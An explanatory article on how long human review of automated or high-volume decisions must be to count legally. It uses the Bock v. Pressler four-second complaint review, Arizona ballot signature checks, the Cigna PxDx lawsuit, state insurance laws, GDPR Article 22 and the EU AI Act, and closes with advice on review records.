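An office that decides which cases to review must also find out whether the law entitles people to a review and how thorough it has to be. Some laws limit the pace of review, as American rules do for Pap test slides. Most set no minimum time and only describe the reviewer's task, such as to compare, inquire or use independent judgment, so a court may have to decide whether anyone could have done that in the time recorded. A New Jersey judge held that four seconds was too short for a lawyer to approve a lawsuit, but an Arizona judge refused to find fault with ballot signature comparisons that allegedly took less than two seconds each.

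### Four seconds for a lawsuit

In 2011 the law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock in New Jersey over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Software and non-lawyer staff prepared the one-page complaint, and a lawyer named Ralph Gulko approved it. Gulko reviewed 300 to 400 complaints on an average day and sometimes as many as 1,000. On the day he approved Bock's, he reviewed 673 and rejected 10. The firm's computer records show he had Bock's file open for four seconds.

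The daily count alone would have been weaker evidence, since it allows up to 43 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day. Four seconds is too short to read the complaint, because its allegations run to about 70 words, which would take an average reader about 18 seconds.

Bock sued the firm under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that bars debt collectors from making false or misleading representations. Courts had already held that a collection letter from a lawyer misleads the debtor if no lawyer has meaningfully reviewed the case, a doctrine known as *meaningful attorney involvement*. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), federal judge Kevin McNulty extended the doctrine to lawsuits. He held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has reasonably inquired into whether the facts and the law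 support it, so a lawyer can break the rule even if the debtor owes the full amount.

The firm argued that consumer debt cases are simple and that its forms and software were adequate. McNulty did not object to automation. But nobody at the firm had read the credit card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to the company suing Bock, and the software hadn't checked them either. The first claim in the complaint was still that this company owned the account. The staff's earlier checks could not replace the lawyer's own inquiry. McNulty allowed that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned the documents' contents some other way.

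On appeal, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission supported Bock, arguing that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). The article gives four seconds as Gulko's average, but McNulty's opinion gives it as the time for Bock's file only.

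The appeals court never ruled on the length of the review. In 2016 it set the judgment aside and asked McNulty to decide whether Bock had suffered the concrete harm that a federal lawsuit requires. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock had and restored the judgment. The damages were $1,000, the most the law allows a person who proves no financial loss. A firm that files hundreds of complaints a day could easily afford that unless many debtors sued.

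The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could seek larger penalties. insideARM's *CFPB Files Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* connects the bureau's position in Bock's case with its action against Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm. The bureau sued that firm in 2014, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed about 130,000 lawsuits in two years. If he worked 1,700 hours a year and did nothing else, he would have had an average of at most 94 seconds for each. The firm settled in 2015 for $3.1 million and agreed not to sue without specific documents showing that the debt was accurate and enforceable. In 2016 Pressler and Pressler accepted similar terms and a $1 million penalty. A regulator can check whether a firm has the required documents more easily than whether a lawyer spent enough time on each lawsuit, but having the documents doesn't prove that anyone read them.

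### Two seconds for a signature

Most Arizona voters cast early ballots (Axios, *Kari Lake fails in legal challenge to Arizona governor's race loss*, 2023). The voter signs an affidavit on the envelope, and the county must compare that signature with the voter's registration record. Kari Lake, who lost the 2022 governor's race, argued that reviewers in Maricopa County had spent less than two seconds on each of about 274,000 signatures, and less than one second on 70,000 of those. She argued that this was too fast to count as a comparison at all.

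Peter Thompson, a state superior court judge, rejected the argument in his *Under Advisement Ruling* (2023). He found no minimum time in the statute: "Not one second, not three seconds, and not six seconds." Under the statute, the county must accept an envelope if the responsible official is "satisfied" that the signatures correspond. Thompson concluded that the official's satisfaction was decisive and that a court could not repeat the comparison. He added that even if he had to consider whether the comparisons were adequate, the evidence showed that reviewers had compared the signatures in every instance Lake asked him to evaluate.

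One reviewer testified that the work had been hasty and perhaps less thorough than she would have liked. Thompson took her testimony as evidence that the review had taken place. Lake had not challenged any individual signature, so she had to prove that the county had not carried out the process at all. The county had used 153 first-level reviewers, 43 second-level reviewers and two ongoing audits.

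The ruling doesn't confirm the times Lake gave. Thompson let her expert use a chart of them to illustrate his testimony but did not admit it as evidence of how long the reviews took. The staffing figures suggest reviewers may have had more time than they used. If 153 people shared 1.3 million signatures and each worked 80 hours, they had about 34 seconds per signature. Very short reviews might then have been easy matches or the work of a few careless people. An Arizona appeals court upheld the result in 2024.

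### Why the outcomes differed

The most important difference is the work each rule required. Gulko had to look into whether the claim had a factual and legal basis, and four seconds is too short to find and read a credit card agreement. A signature reviewer has both signatures on the screen and may see almost at once that they match. Thompson accepted that consistent signatures need only a cursory look. A review of less than a second is harder to defend because it leaves time for at most three glances at the two signatures.

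The rules also differ in who decides whether a review was adequate. A court can decide for itself whether a lawyer's inquiry was reasonable, so it can treat a very short time as evidence that the lawyer made no inquiry. Under a rule that depends on whether the official was personally satisfied, a log showing an equally short time is much weaker evidence. It may still help to show that nobody looked, for example if a reviewer approved envelopes without displaying the signatures.

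Bock also had a much easier case to prove. He had to show what happened to one document, and the firm did not dispute its own computer record. Lake had to prove misconduct that affected the election result, by clear and convincing evidence, which is stricter than the usual civil standard. Thompson noted that even if he had found grounds to disqualify all 70,000 ballots, removing them in proportion to each candidate's votes would not have made Lake the winner.

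### The doctor who pushes the button

The suit over PxDx, the process in which Cigna's doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, raises the same issue. The complaint relies on both California law and the terms of the insurance plans. It alleges that Cigna's policies require a "Medical Director" to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, but that software makes that decision in practice.

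Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the suit proceed in March 2025. The table summarises his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

| Claim | Went ahead for | Dismissed for |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly refused benefits | Nobody | All six plaintiffs |
| Cigna broke its duty to follow the plans | Abbas, Dababneh, Rentsch | Bredlow, Kisting-Leung, Thornhill |
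| Cigna broke California's unfair competition law | Abbas, Dababneh | The other four |

Drozd dismissed the first claim because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He gave them a chance to correct this.

The second claim rests on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because its medical directors used PxDx. Drozd assumed, without deciding, that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, but held that it could not read them to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This reasoning depends on who makes the decision, so having a doctor spend a minute watching the software work would not be enough either.

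Review time mattered more to the third claim. The California statute behind it allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the plaintiffs alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm. Neither the plans nor the statute sets a minimum time, but he treated the short time as support for the claim that no doctor had made the decisions.

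At this stage a judge decides only whether the complaint states a plausible claim (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Cigna can still try to prove that its doctors did more than the complaint alleges. In its answer, Cigna (2025) denied that any of its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA. It has also said that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (2025).

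Three plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow, lost the second and third claims because of Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that no such letters existed for the three. They offered no evidence to the contrary. On the evidence before the court, therefore, PxDx played no part in the first plaintiff's ultrasound claim.

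By August 2026 the case had not reached trial, and no court had allowed the plaintiffs to represent other policyholders as a class. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna and the two plaintiffs then named, Dababneh and Rentsch, reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs request class status on 29 October 2026 and finish their written arguments for it in March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Lawyers are coordinating testimony with a second PxDx case in Connecticut. If the documents Cigna produced include logs for individual claims, they could show whether the 1.2-second average came from brief looks at each claim or from batches that nobody opened.

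### State laws on insurers' doctors

California later made its rule more specific with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer gains little by arguing over which one it uses.

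Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each refusal of a claim or prior authorisation as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Signing fifty refusals with one click, or pasting a nurse's conclusion into a file without examining it, would therefore be hard to defend.

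Neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. California has deadlines for answering requests, but those limit how long patients wait. They can put more pressure on reviewers if the insurer doesn't hire enough of them.

Reading the required material still takes a minimum amount of time. If a patient's relevant history is 500 words long, an average reader needs about two minutes to read it. A doctor who refused 60 such requests in an hour would struggle to show that she had considered each history, unless she had read the files earlier. An Arizona insurer could reply, as Thompson did about signatures, that the statute sets no minimum time. That reply would be weaker here because the law requires independent judgment on an individual case, which is closer to the inquiry expected of Gulko than to a comparison of two signatures.

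These laws don't protect everyone with health insurance. Drozd held that ERISA did not displace California's rule on who may refuse care, because the rule regulates insurance. But ERISA generally prevents states from applying insurance laws to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. People in those employers' plans may have to rely on the plan's promises about review, as the PxDx plaintiffs do in their second claim.

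### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. A company may therefore want to show that a human took part in a decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require this involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

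The guidelines set no minimum time but, as with SB 1120, an auditor can estimate how long it takes to consider the relevant data and compare that with the review times in the log. The Dutch data protection authority addressed workload more directly in a 2025 consultation, listing time pressure among the factors that can undermine human intervention.

Under changes that took effect in February 2026, UK law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, warns in its guidance on AI that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Both conditions are needed because routine agreement alone is weak evidence that reviewers aren't assessing the output.

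Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the article doesn't specify this. An employer could therefore still give reviewers only 12 seconds per file, even if the provider designed the review screen well.

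The act's closest thing to a staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This at least doubles the number of reviews, but each could still be very short.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR already applies and requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. A European employer without records of its reviews is therefore in a weaker position than Maricopa County was, because Lake had to prove that the county's review had not happened.

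### Records that a review took place

Gulko's four seconds came from his own firm's computers, but an employer that doesn't record review times can still face evidence of fast reviews. Anyone who obtains the number of cases and the reviewers' hours can calculate a maximum average time per case, and without recorded times the employer has nothing to show that a particular case got more time. The missing PxDx letters show that ordinary business records can also help a company's defence.

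| Record for each decision | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Reviewer's name, qualifications and power to reject | The right person decided |
| Times when she opened the case and gave her verdict | She had time to do the work |
| Documents she opened | She had access to what the rule told her to consider |
| The machine's proposal, and when she first saw it | Whether she saw the evidence first |
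| A reason that mentions a fact from the file | She considered this particular case |
| Number of cases signed in the same action | She did not approve a batch |

No single entry in the record proves that the reviewer thought about the case, and software can draft even a convincing reason. The record is stronger evidence when its entries fit together, for example when she cites a fact from page nine and the log shows that she opened that page before writing her reason.

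The employer should also record earlier work that makes a short review reasonable. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour on a credit card agreement that applies to 5,000 accounts. She doesn't need to reread it for every account, but the log should link each case to that earlier review and show that she checked the right version. The employer should also record work by nurses or clerks under their own names, because some rules allow the reviewer to rely on it and others require her own judgment.

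Records for the whole office should include rotas, quotas, time allotments and the instructions reviewers received. Results from seeded errors and blind second reviews matter most when reviewers are fast. If a complaint is about pace, evidence that reviewers catch 90 percent of known errors at 20 seconds per decision is a much better answer than a manager's statement that they are experienced. Under a law that requires an individual review, the office would still have to show that the person who complained got one.

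The employer should use appeal periods and the time limits for lawsuits to decide how long to keep these records. Cigna refused Rentsch's claim in February 2018, more than five years before the PxDx suit began, and the parties were still gathering evidence in 2026. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but six months would have been far too short in his case. The employer should also save the version of the file that the reviewer saw, because later additions could make it look as if she had ignored evidence that wasn't there when she decided.
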